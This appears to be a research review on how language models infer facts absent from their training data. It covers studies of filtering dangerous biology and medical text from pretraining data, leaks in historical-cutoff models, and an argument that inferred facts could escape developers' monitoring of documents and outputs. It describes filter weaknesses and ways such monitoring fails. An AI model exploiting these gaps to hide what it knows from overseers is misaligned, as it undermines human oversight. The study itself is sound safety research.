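A smaller example shows why. Ada and Ben live in Paris, and Cleo and Dan live in Tokyo. Ada likes jazz and Cleo likes reggae. The training data doesn't include what music Ben and Dan like.

Only the lead of one answer over its rival matters here, so the table reduces to two rows. The relation columns are the same for everyone, so we can leave them out. Suppose the model answers a training question correctly only if the lead is at least 1.

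| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris over Tokyo | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Jazz over reggae | 1 | *x* | −1 | −*x* |

Every value of *x* fits the training data equally well, so the value the model learns depends on a tendency of gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Once the model answers every training question correctly, it can still lower its loss by making the leads larger, so the weights keep growing. Over a long training run, they tend to grow in the proportions that achieve the required leads with the smallest weights overall.

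For the merged version, "smallest" refers to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The sum of squares in the table is 6 + 2*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 0, where the model favors neither jazz nor reggae for Ben. The training process also shows why. Jazz and reggae are equally wrong answers to a question about Ben's city, so training on that question lowers both scores by the same amount.

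With separate matrices, training keeps down the squared entries of *W*_O and *W*_V instead. For a given product *M*, the lowest possible value of half their sum is the nuclear norm of *M*, which is the sum of its singular values. (These measure how strongly each independent pattern contributes to the table.) For a table with two rows *p* and *q*,

(nuclear norm)² = |*p*|² + |*q*|² + 2√(|*p*|²|*q*|² − (*p*·*q*)²).

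Here |*p*|² = 4, |*q*|² = 2 + 2*x*² and *p*·*q* = 2 + 2*x*, which gives

(nuclear norm)² = 6 + 2*x*² + 4|1 − *x*|.

At *x* = 0 the squared norm is 10, so the norm is 3.16. At *x* = 1 the squared norm is 8, so the norm is 2.83, the lowest value possible. The model therefore predicts that Ben likes jazz as confidently as it predicts the learned fact that Ada does.

When *x* = 1, the two rows are identical, so the model can represent each person with one number, positive for Ada and Ben and negative for Cleo and Dan. Training on the sentence about Paris makes Ben's number positive, and training on Ada's sentences makes the output matrix map a positive number to both Paris and jazz. Ben's number therefore produces both answers at once, without the model reasoning from Ben to Paris and then from Paris to jazz, which would normally take at least two layers.

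This calculation doesn't use the meanings of the words. If French and Japanese replace the music, the same algebra produces a true conclusion.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version. If each group has *m*₁ people with both attributes and *m*₂ with only the first, the right answer leads by at least √(*m*₁/*m*₂) or 1, whichever is smaller. With the 4 and 16 people in their language-model experiment, the minimum lead would be 0.5. One person with both attributes is enough to make the lead positive. The proof idealises training by considering its limit in the very long run, holding the attention weights fixed, and assuming that training finds the best solution of its kind, which the researchers conjecture but do not prove for this case.

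### From one layer to many

The result explains how an arbitrary association can arise without any prior knowledge. Its main weakness as an account of large models is that they have a great deal of prior knowledge. The one-layer model starts with unrelated symbols, so Paris is initially no closer to French than to Mandarin. The model therefore can't explain why reshuffling the countries did so much damage in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

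Mehri and Schütze's study is the best later test, although they didn't design it as one. They took 70 relations that models know from pretraining, such as the continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then finetuned 11 open models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, on sentences about a fictional novel in which Paris has the crab as its emblem. No sentence mentioned continents. They tested whether the models would also give the crab to Munich, which is also in Europe.

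Success on new places depended on the relation. For each relation, the researchers tested beforehand how well a simple linear classifier could read the original answer (here, the continent) from the model's activations. Within each model, this score correlated with success on new places at 0.87 to 0.92. How well the model could state the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. In one of the models, labels from 13 other categories gave almost the same results as animals.

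This supports half of Huang and colleagues' account. A model can extend a link to other members of a group even when the link makes no sense, as long as it already represents those members in a similar way. In the one-layer model, Ben and Ada end up with the same number because they share a city. In a large model, whether two places share a feature like this varies between relations, and a one-layer theory can't predict it.

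The classifier also predicted some of the mistakes. When a finetuned model gave a place the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze translated the animal back into the answer it stood for. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of these errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among places. So a model that gives Munich the zebra may be applying a good rule to the wrong location for Munich.

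Depth causes other difficulties. Models sometimes fail to chain two facts, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes some of these failures to a mismatch between the layers that represent the intermediate answer and the layers that reason from it. A one-layer model can't have this problem, and it also can't show the difference between early and late layers that Feng and colleagues found.

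The built-in preference for small weights may also be weaker than the theory suggests. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), it was no longer enough for models to answer two-step questions once the data became more complex. Starting from smaller weights or adding weight decay restored most of this ability. If the same holds for arbitrary associations, the training settings that help a model combine facts correctly would also help it combine unrelated facts.

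### Other ways to get a false answer

Finetuning can also cause false answers without the model joining two attributes. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that training on little-known facts can teach a model to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has the right one stored. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also examines a model's attention to names after it learns new facts. Mixing in some facts the model already knows towards the end of training restores this attention and reduces the errors.

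These accounts can't replace Huang and colleagues' explanation. A model that ignored names would have a mean rank of about 4.5, the same as random guessing. The mean ranks for Gemma, Mistral and OLMo are far lower, so these models must have used the name. The two kinds of error also need different remedies, because paying more attention to Ben's name would not stop a model from concluding that he likes jazz.

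### An association is simpler than a latent fact

Huang and colleagues' task is much easier than inferring a city from distances. The training data states the second attribute for some people, so the model has seen "Assembly" as an answer and only has to extend it to others. The model chooses from five answers, and the examples contain no noise. In Locations, no document gives "Paris" as an answer. One coin flip also provides almost no evidence, whereas in the one-layer theory a single person with both attributes is enough.

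The nuclear-norm theory therefore doesn't explain how GPT-3.5 identified Paris or learned the direction of a coin's bias, because it doesn't account for the accumulation of noisy evidence or for a concept acquired in pretraining to which a steering vector could point. A false conclusion in Huang and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show that inductive OOCR is unreliable when evidence is plentiful. Five hundred distances are enough to rule out London. The risk is greatest when there is little evidence and a model infers the rest from what usually occurs together.

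Mehri and Schütze's experiment is an intermediate case. The model has to infer a latent fact, the rule that emblems follow continents, from examples that never state it, but each example is still exact.

### Confidence does not separate true from false

Users could discard a model's false conclusions if the model were noticeably less sure of them. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are less sure, using 20,000 invented people whose surnames hinted at other attributes, such as birthplace. The surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers drew the attribute at random. They trained small models on half of these people and asked about people the models had never seen.

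Some methods for detecting made-up answers, including measures of the model's uncertainty and classifiers that use its activations, worked well at ρ = 0, but most of them failed at ρ = 0.9. The researchers also trained models to say "I don't know" about strangers, and the models did so less often as ρ rose. Models with a billion weights were no better at this than models with 100 million.

At ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname would be right at least nine times out of ten for people drawn from the same population, but it is a mistake to present that guess as knowledge. The researchers also prove that a simpler kind of learning system, if it generalises well, will be confident about unseen cases wherever such a correlation is strong. Unsupported answers are easy to detect in a system that only memorises, but such a system can't infer anything.

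The failure seen in the controlled experiment also appears in large models, including GPT-5. On factual questions, the models were more confident and more consistent over ten attempts when the things named in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers could run the full set of detectors on only two open models, and most of the detectors did barely better than chance on the answers with the strongest associations. Shared articles are a rough measure of association, and the models tested are from 2025.

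Suppose the training data shows that four chemicals from one family are toxic and identifies a fifth only as a member of that family. The model infers that the fifth is also toxic. If toxicity comes from the structure the family shares, the model has probably recovered a fact that someone may have tried to censor. If chemists published on those four only because they were toxic, the conclusion may well be false. The documents and the model's confidence could be identical in both cases.

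Someone worried about what a model has inferred therefore can't treat a fluent, confident answer as proof that it has the dangerous fact, or safely assume that the answer is wrong. A chemist who relies on the model can't tell whether the answer is right either, and has no warning that it was inferred. The developer is better placed to judge because it can compare the answer with the documents it removed.

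## Removing facts from pretraining data

A developer that filters its training data can keep the removed documents and train a second model on the unfiltered text for comparison. Three recent studies did this with models trained from scratch, which is much closer to real censorship than finetuning a finished model on a few thousand sentences. The studies tested how thoroughly filtering removes a subject. Some of their results are also relevant to whether a model can infer the subject from the remaining text, though the experiments were not designed to test this.

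### Removing whole documents

The largest models, with 6.9 billion weights, are those in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a richer mixture that included scientific papers. They tried to remove from the training data biology that might help someone build a weapon. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used a public set of questions on subjects such as virology, genetic engineering and bioterrorism.

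Their filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it labels dangerous. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main text and 9.4% of those in the final mixture. With the classifier, the filter removed 5.0% of the final mixture.

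| Filter on the main text | Filter on the final mixture | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Guessing gives 25% on both biology tests. The filtered models scored about 10 points above that on the multiple-choice test, but a model can gain some of those points by comparing the options. Choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could answer them from the options alone. In the other test, the model is given only the question, and the researchers compare the probabilities it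 assigns to the four answers. The filtered models scored close to chance on this test.

A score close to chance still leaves room for some knowledge. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

By this formula, the unfiltered model could answer about 15% of the questions without guessing, and the model with the strictest filter could answer none. But the test has only 1,076 questions, so chance typically shifts a score by about 1.3 points. The strictest filter's score of 24.4% is therefore consistent with a model that can answer up to about 3% of the questions, or some 30, without guessing. Even the unfiltered model, which was trained on the facts, reached only 15%, so a model of this size would be unlikely to answer many questions when it had to infer the facts.

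The filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. The questions were designed so that a layperson could answer them from the abstract, so this mostly tests reading comprehension, but it does show that the models could follow a text on the subject.

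Filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. They withstood over ten times as much retraining as models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. This resistance is better evidence against hidden inference than the test scores, because if the filtered models had inferred most of the facts without showing it in the tests, a little retraining should have revealed them.

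O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of the documents. Other researchers had less success filtering out toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Filtering should work worst on a precise fact whose evidence is widely scattered, like the identity of City 50337. An average score doesn't show how many dangerous facts are of this kind.

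### Removing single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical sentences from documents and kept the rest. A gardening document, for example, would lose only its sentence about treating a snake bite. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to leave biology intact. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, in which a classifier had labelled every token as medical or not.

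The experiments tested two ways of removing medical tokens. With masking, the tokens stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With full removal, a marker replaces each medical token, so the input shows only that something is missing.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown, *C*_f/*C*_b, where *C*_f is the computation used to train the filtered model and *C*_b is the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed whole documents and over 7,000 when they removed tokens. The second figure seems to be an extrapolation. Computation grows roughly with the square of model size in these experiments, so 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation would train a model with about 22 million weights, well below the smallest in the comparison.

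The slowdown increased with model size, which suggests that these models inferred little. Larger models should be better at working out medicine from biology and everyday text, so substantial inference would have made the slowdown shrink as models grew. The filtered models still improved at predicting medical text with size, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones, and some of that improvement may have come from inference. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

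The researchers did not count psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, pregnancy or non-medical biochemistry as medicine, so the filter aimed to keep text on these subjects, which left the models plenty to infer from. Yet the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A judge model also rated the token-filtered models' free-response answers to consumers' health questions correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

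Some of the wrong answers look like inferences from the remaining text. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models answered that a cold involves low temperatures. One of them gave regular lung cleaning and maintenance, and keeping the lung out of the sun, as ways to prevent lung cancer. These are reasonable guesses for a model trained on a lot of text about cold weather and equipment maintenance but little about medicine. They are the kind of false conclusion that Huang and colleagues studied, and a model that fills a gap this way will not recover the censored fact.

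Masking is closer to a test of implicit evidence than full removal is, because the model can see how ordinary words follow medical ones. Rathi and Radford, citing *Connecting the Dots*, warn that a model might learn something useful about the masked words from this. Their results fit the warning. The masked model needed only about a quarter as much retraining as a model trained with the tokens removed to reach the unfiltered model's performance on medical text. But familiarity with the vocabulary could also have made retraining faster, even if the masked model had inferred no medical facts.

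Removing a subject from pretraining data also weakens distinctions that a model might need for inference. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the activations of their smallest models to separate texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. The classifiers did much worse after token filtering, although the models could still tell medical text from other text. Weaker distinctions should make it harder for a model to infer a fact by linking it to an existing concept.

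### Training against the removed text

Even a careful filter may be wrong about which documents teach a subject, so *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also trains the model against the subject. The researchers removed the documents that a classifier rated most medical, which held 20% of all tokens, and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on the rest. After every 50 ordinary updates, they made one update in the opposite direction, called gradient ascent, on the most medical of the removed documents, so that the model gave this text a lower probability.

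The figures below are for the largest models. The first three columns give the increase in loss on the correct answers compared with an unfiltered model, so a higher number means the model is worse at the subject.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million tokens |
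| Document filtering and suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million tokens |

The last column shows how much retraining on medical papers the model needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. With suppression, it needed about 20 times as much as with document filtering alone. But the amounts are tiny: 100,000 tokens is roughly the length of a novel, and nobody could learn medicine from that many tokens of research papers. Either the measure mostly captures the papers' style and vocabulary, or the filtered model already had much of the unfiltered model's knowledge. The first seems more likely, and it would make the measure a poor test of whether a model has particular facts.

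Suppression could in principle work against inferred facts as well as memorised ones, because it penalises the model for predicting a true statement, however the model learned it. Filtering can only remove evidence. The effect of suppression spread beyond the documents used for it, to medical papers and exam questions from other sources. This is useful to a developer, but it makes the experiment less informative about inference, because a suppressed model that fails a question may never have worked out the answer, or may have worked it out and then learned to avoid it.

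Glarou and Jaggi raise a related worry that, under suppression without filtering, a large enough model might satisfy both kinds of training by retaining medical knowledge while giving medical text a low probability. Suppression also exposes the model to the censored documents, which filtering alone does not.

### Evidence that slipped through

When a filtered model can state a fact that was supposed to be removed from its training data, leakage is usually the first explanation to check. Rathi and Radford describe how GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English web pages, learned some basic French, evidently from a few French phrases in the English documents. Someone who knew only that the documents were in English might have wrongly concluded that the model had inferred the French.

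Medical text is scattered in much the same way. About 77% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's training data contained medical tokens, but their document classifier flagged only 18% as medical. More than half of all documents would therefore have stayed in the training data with some medical words in them. This probably explains much of the difference between the 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns.

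The filter in *Deep Ignorance* must have leaked too, but it is hard to tell how much. Its word list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, though most of these were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The researchers chose the relevant web pages from those the word list flags, so the test couldn't measure how many web pages it misses. A lenient version of the full filter removed 0.94% of the main text, or about 3.9 million documents. If the word list missed 2% of the relevant documents, nearly 80,000 would have remained.

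Rathi and Radford's experiments with bad labels offer a way to separate the two explanations. They flipped a random share of the classifier's labels, so that more medical tokens got through, and trained models of up to 521 million weights on the filtered data. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. If the filtered models had inferred most of their medical knowledge from harmless text, a little extra leakage should have made less difference. The experiment can't show what would happen with no leakage, because even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens.

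A more direct test would compare three models. The first trains on all the data, the second on data without explicit statements of a fact, and the third on data without either those statements or the implicit evidence for the fact. If the second model answers questions about the fact more accurately than the third, it has used the implicit evidence. The difference between the first two shows only how much the explicit statements helped.

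The comparison of filters in *Deep Ignorance* comes fairly close to testing whether models can infer removed facts from the documents that remain. One might expect to find harmless evidence for a dangerous fact in documents that contain two technical terms but pass the classifier. The strict version of the filter discards these documents, while the two-stage version keeps them. If models used them to infer the missing facts, models trained with the two-stage version should have scored higher in biology. Averaged over the two biology tests, the four filtered models scored between 29.9% and 31.0%, a range small enough to be due to chance. So at 6.9 billion weights, these documents gave the model little or nothing it could use in the tests.

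That result has two weaknesses as a test of inference. The word list misses implicit evidence that contains no technical terms, and all the filtered models had equal access to that evidence. The classifier's threshold was also very low, so it probably discarded many of the most informative harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

A model's score can rise even if it hasn't learned the facts being tested. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents with deliberately false statements about the subject, hoping to make them more ignorant, but their scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing which answer sounds right.

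Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text may strengthen a dangerous ability without containing the knowledge the classifier looks for. They suggest filtering by influence instead, by estimating how much each piece of text improves the model at the unwanted task. This should catch a harmless-looking document that teaches a lot by itself. It would have more trouble with cases like the coin flips, where each example has almost no influence and only their combined effect matters.

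### Models that have read only old books

A model trained on text from before a certain date provides a natural experiment, because every later event and discovery is a censored fact. The developer can filter documents by date instead of deciding which ones state each fact, but dating documents correctly is difficult.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text came from digitised books in Harvard's library. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes. Answers written by a modern model would have introduced modern ideas, so every answer used to train the model as a chat assistant contains only words from an old source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this".

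To look for leakage, they first measured how improbable 2,344 historical events were under the model. For each event, they summed the negative log probabilities it assigned to the tokens of a short description and the year, then converted the total to bits per byte of text. The base model's average, measured before chat training, rose from 1.24 for events up to the cutoff to 1.60 for later ones. A modern model showed no such rise around 1913.

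They then asked the model about 1,744 of the events, all of which a modern model had answered questions about correctly. The strict rule required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the lenient rule required only the detail. The table includes two other historical models.

| Model | Cutoff | Before the cutoff (strict / lenient) | After the cutoff (strict / lenient) |
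|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 model | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |

For the 1913 model, 0.1% is one question out of 1,168, and 0.6% is seven. These small counts are evidence against much leakage, although the model also forgot or never learned most of what happened before 1913.

The result provides little evidence about inference, because almost nothing in these questions follows from earlier evidence. Nobody could work out from text written up to 1913 that a particular treaty would be signed in 1950. Such facts are more useful for detecting leaks, since a correct date or name from after the cutoff can only come from a leak or a lucky guess. Passing the lenient rule is weaker evidence of a leak, because a model told that an act abolished segregation could easily add a correct detail by common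 sense.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their likely sources. Their model could give 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an earlier version could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library catalogue had dated each volume of some long-running series by the year the series began. A volume on mineral resources that mentioned the new republic was therefore dated 1882, and a record of the House of Representatives that mentioned the Civil Rights Act was dated 1789. The model could also give 1919 as the year the International Labour Organization was founded. The researchers have not found the source, but this must be a leak too, because the model could not have inferred the year.

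Talkie is a larger model, with 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Later facts leaked into it too. According to Luo and colleagues, it could name the American president of 1936.

Scientific discoveries make a better test of inference, because the evidence for them often appears in print years before the discovery. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a similar attempt, which used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-1900 to explain why the physics of its time fails to account for results such as the photoelectric effect. The model scored 0.58 on the developer's own test. But its prompt includes the experimental results, so the model is reasoning from evidence it was given, and the score doesn't show that it inferred anything during training.

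The training data may also include text from after 1900. That description gives the starting point as a model trained on 22 billion tokens from before 1900. But according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes another version, the standard starting model of that size was trained on some later text. The two seem to be the same model. If so, part of the score could come from physics in its training data. Reinforcement learning can add to the problem, because the scoring may draw on modern physics and the rewards would then pass some of it to the model.

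### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious version of this test, as The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). A developer would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis intends it to test whether AI has reached human-level general intelligence.

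In some ways this would also be a good test of whether a model can infer censored facts, because in 1911 no document stated general relativity but much of the evidence for it was available. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces.

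But success would not necessarily involve out-of-context reasoning. If the model could write pages of calculations before answering, it might derive the theory as a physicist would, without having inferred anything during training. Testing for inductive OOCR would mean asking for a consequence of the theory, such as the angle by which the Sun bends starlight passing its edge, and requiring an immediate answer. Einstein published a value of 0.83 arcseconds in 1911, and the finished theory gives about 1.7. A model that immediately answered 0.83 would probably be recalling the 1911 paper. If it answered 1.7, it would have either inferred something from the remaining data or read text that should have been removed.

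Questions about arbitrary facts could help to show whether the model inferred the figure of 1.7 or learned it from leaked text. Later text that gives the figure is likely to mention the 1919 eclipse expeditions that tested it. If the model also knew about the expeditions, the figure almost certainly leaked. If it didn't, inference would be more plausible, though a leaked table of constants might contain only the number.

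Existing historical models are poorly suited to the test. They are much smaller than the leading models and were trained on much less text, and the 1913 model's data is almost entirely in English. Einstein published his early papers on relativity in German, so that data may not include the evidence a model would need.

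## Monitoring what a model has learned

A developer can check what a model has learned by reading the documents it trained on and by reading what it writes. According to *Connecting the Dots*, inductive OOCR could defeat both checks. The argument runs as follows:

1. When a developer deletes every statement of a dangerous fact, implicit evidence for it stays in the training data.
2. A model can infer the fact from that evidence during training.
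3. The model can then use the fact without stating it.
4. Somebody who reads all the documents and all the outputs may therefore still not find out that the model knows the fact.

Each premise is easy to defend as a claim about what can happen, but a developer also needs to know how often it happens, and there is much less evidence on that.

### Does enough evidence survive?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) deleted ordinary facts from the training data of small models. They trained a model on English Wikipedia and tested which facts it had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They then deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a learned fact, and for less common names, they also deleted sentences that mentioned only one half. Finally, they trained a second model from scratch on the remaining text.

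The first model had learned 20.5% of 3,221 facts, or about 660. The second failed on 261 of these but got the other 60% or so right. In a similar pair of models trained on other text, the second failed on 52 of about 113 learned facts and got the rest right. Lucky guessing can't explain these correct answers, because a fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first, usually among dozens, in three different wordings.

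Inference does not account for all of this. The filter checked each sentence separately, so "It is the capital of Poland" could stay in the data right after a sentence about Warsaw. A model may also favour Warsaw for any question about a Polish city because it is the most famous one. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such cases to preferences for certain answers and to transfer from related facts. Whatever the cause, a developer who filtered the data to keep the model from learning the fact would have failed.

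The main objection is that developers can remove a whole subject instead of single sentences, which also removes much of the implicit evidence. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored close to chance when they had no answer options to compare. Some dangerous facts are also experimental results that nobody could have predicted, and harmless text doesn't imply them.

### Do models make the inference?

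The five tasks in *Connecting the Dots* show that models can infer facts that no training document states, at least in finetuning. Grammar offers a way to test this in pretraining, because a model has to learn most grammatical rules from examples. Researchers could delete every sentence that shows a rule at work and check whether the model still learns the rule.

Two groups got different results when they deleted examples of a rule from the training text. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, report that when Patil and colleagues tried this for 15 kinds of rule in 2024, the effects were generally modest. Sindlinger and colleagues tried four kinds with far more text, up to 5.6 billion tokens. In their larger runs, the deletions lowered accuracy to chance or below for three of the four. One of these concerned words like "anymore", which normally need a negation,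 so "I'm not playing anymore" is fine but "I'm playing anymore" is not. The model trained on all the text preferred the right sentence 86% of the time, compared with 54% for the model trained without the examples and 50% for guessing.

The damage also grew with the amount of training text, whereas one would expect it to shrink if models got better at using indirect evidence as they learned more. The two groups used different text and different filters, so their results may disagree because one filter missed more than the other.

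*Connecting the Dots* itself contains the strongest objection to this premise. It argued in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to show the ability where it mattered for safety, because that would take much more complex reasoning than the paper's tasks did. This was a fair judgement of GPT-3.5, which had trouble with the function 3*x* + 2 and mistook Ankara for Istanbul.

Nobody has shown the 2024 judgement to be wrong, but it is much harder to say whether it still holds. Models have improved greatly since then, and in the Qwen3 family only the largest model showed signs of learning to report its new preferences, so the ability may well grow. But researchers have mostly tested inductive OOCR on models much less capable than today's best, and the filtering studies, which come closest to a realistic case, used models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

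### Using a fact without stating it

A model finetuned on distances between other cities and "City 50337", a code name for Paris, can pick a French dish for City 50337 without ever writing "Paris". *Connecting the Dots* gives further examples in which models invert or combine functions they have learned without stating what those functions are.

Choosing a dish takes only one step beyond the inferred fact, though, while doing something harmful with a fact usually takes many. If a model has to write those steps down, the fact will probably appear among them, and a reader can spot it. So this premise is worrying only to the extent that the model can reason without writing.

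Researchers usually measure this with two-hop questions, which require a model to look up one fact and use it to look up another. In the most careful test, Balesni and colleagues trained models on 693 pairs of invented facts. One pair might give Russ's marriage to Hay and Hay's birthplace, and the combined question would ask where Russ's spouse was born. To teach the models how to answer combined questions, they also trained them on those questions for 450 of the pairs, both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243.

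All four models, including GPT-4o, had learned the individual facts and combined them well when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The two open models gave the right city about the same probability as a randomly chosen answer. The coin experiments had found a raised probability for the right answer even when the models answered wrongly, so its absence here is informative.

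The models did better, and sometimes succeeded, when both facts had appeared in the same training document or when one fact was new and the other came from pretraining, as with the creator of Nadia's favourite programming language.

The results in *Connecting the Dots* follow the same pattern. GPT-3.5 did reasonably well on the food questions, which combine one inferred fact with knowledge from pretraining, but it barely beat the baseline when it had to compose two inferred functions, which combines two new facts. If this holds more generally, a model could silently combine an inferred fact with textbook knowledge long before it could silently combine several inferred facts.

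### Why two new facts are hard to combine

A network's layers run in a fixed order. To answer the question about Russ, the model must find Hay in one layer and look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. It can't do this if the birthplace is stored only in an earlier layer. But order alone can't explain a score at chance, because if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order.

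Balesni and colleagues suggest a further problem, which is that a model's representations of "Hay" as an output and as an input may be too different for one to serve as the other. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, whereas learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Writing the word "Hay" removes this problem because the output then becomes an input.

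*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* compares how many facts models of different sizes can hold. It concludes that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without chain of thought, but only once with it. This suggests that, without chain of thought, the model needs one copy of a fact in an early layer and another in a late one.

Karmim and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies offer a clue about what would make a model store a fact in both places. Some of the extra pretraining text named the intermediate person, for example by identifying someone's friend and then giving the friend's birthday. Other text gave the birthday without naming the friend. Accuracy on new two-step questions stayed at 2% with the first kind of text but rose to 54% with the second, so the models apparently learned to skip a step from text that skips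 it. No version got above 2% on three-step questions.

By this account, a model would struggle to use a censored fact without stating it, because no training document states the fact and so none relies on it to reach another conclusion.

### How current models compare

These failures come from models released by 2024 or from very small ones, so they may be weak evidence about current models. Balesni and colleagues warn that their negative results could come from the artificial way the models learned the facts. They also tested leading models of the time on real facts. All of the models did better when they wrote out their steps, but the gap seemed to narrow as models grew.

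Tests on real facts have the opposite weakness. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model may correctly answer "United States" without working out the year, because that name often appears near hers or because it is a common answer to such questions. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

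Ryan Greenblatt's more recent posts on multi-step reasoning, which Evans calls a notable update on past work, are another reason not to treat the 2024 failures as a limit. A developer would be unwise to assume that a model has to write something down before using it. The objection still applies to some extent to long plans built on several inferred facts, but it applies little to a single inferred fact that completes a procedure the model otherwise knows.

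Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is narrower than it seems, because a developer that filtered its data knows what it removed. It can ask the model about those facts directly, instead of waiting for the model to mention them, and examine the model's activations and weights.

### Asking the model

The obvious way to find out what a model has learned is to ask it, and researchers have tried this on inferred facts more than any other method. The reflection questions in the earlier experiments are examples, as are the questions about a model's own habits. A correct answer is evidence that the model has learned the fact if it was unlikely to guess it, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret because a model can learn a fact and still fail to state it.

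Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each, asking every question eight times. They counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied it more than half the time when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also passed that threshold on four questions without the passage. Two of the questions tested the fact in its usual direction and two in reverse.

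The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but the strongest models still missed 11% or 12%.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. For the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. A censored fact should be at least as hard to recall as a rare one, so wrong answers to a few quick questions are very weak evidence that a model hasn't learned it.

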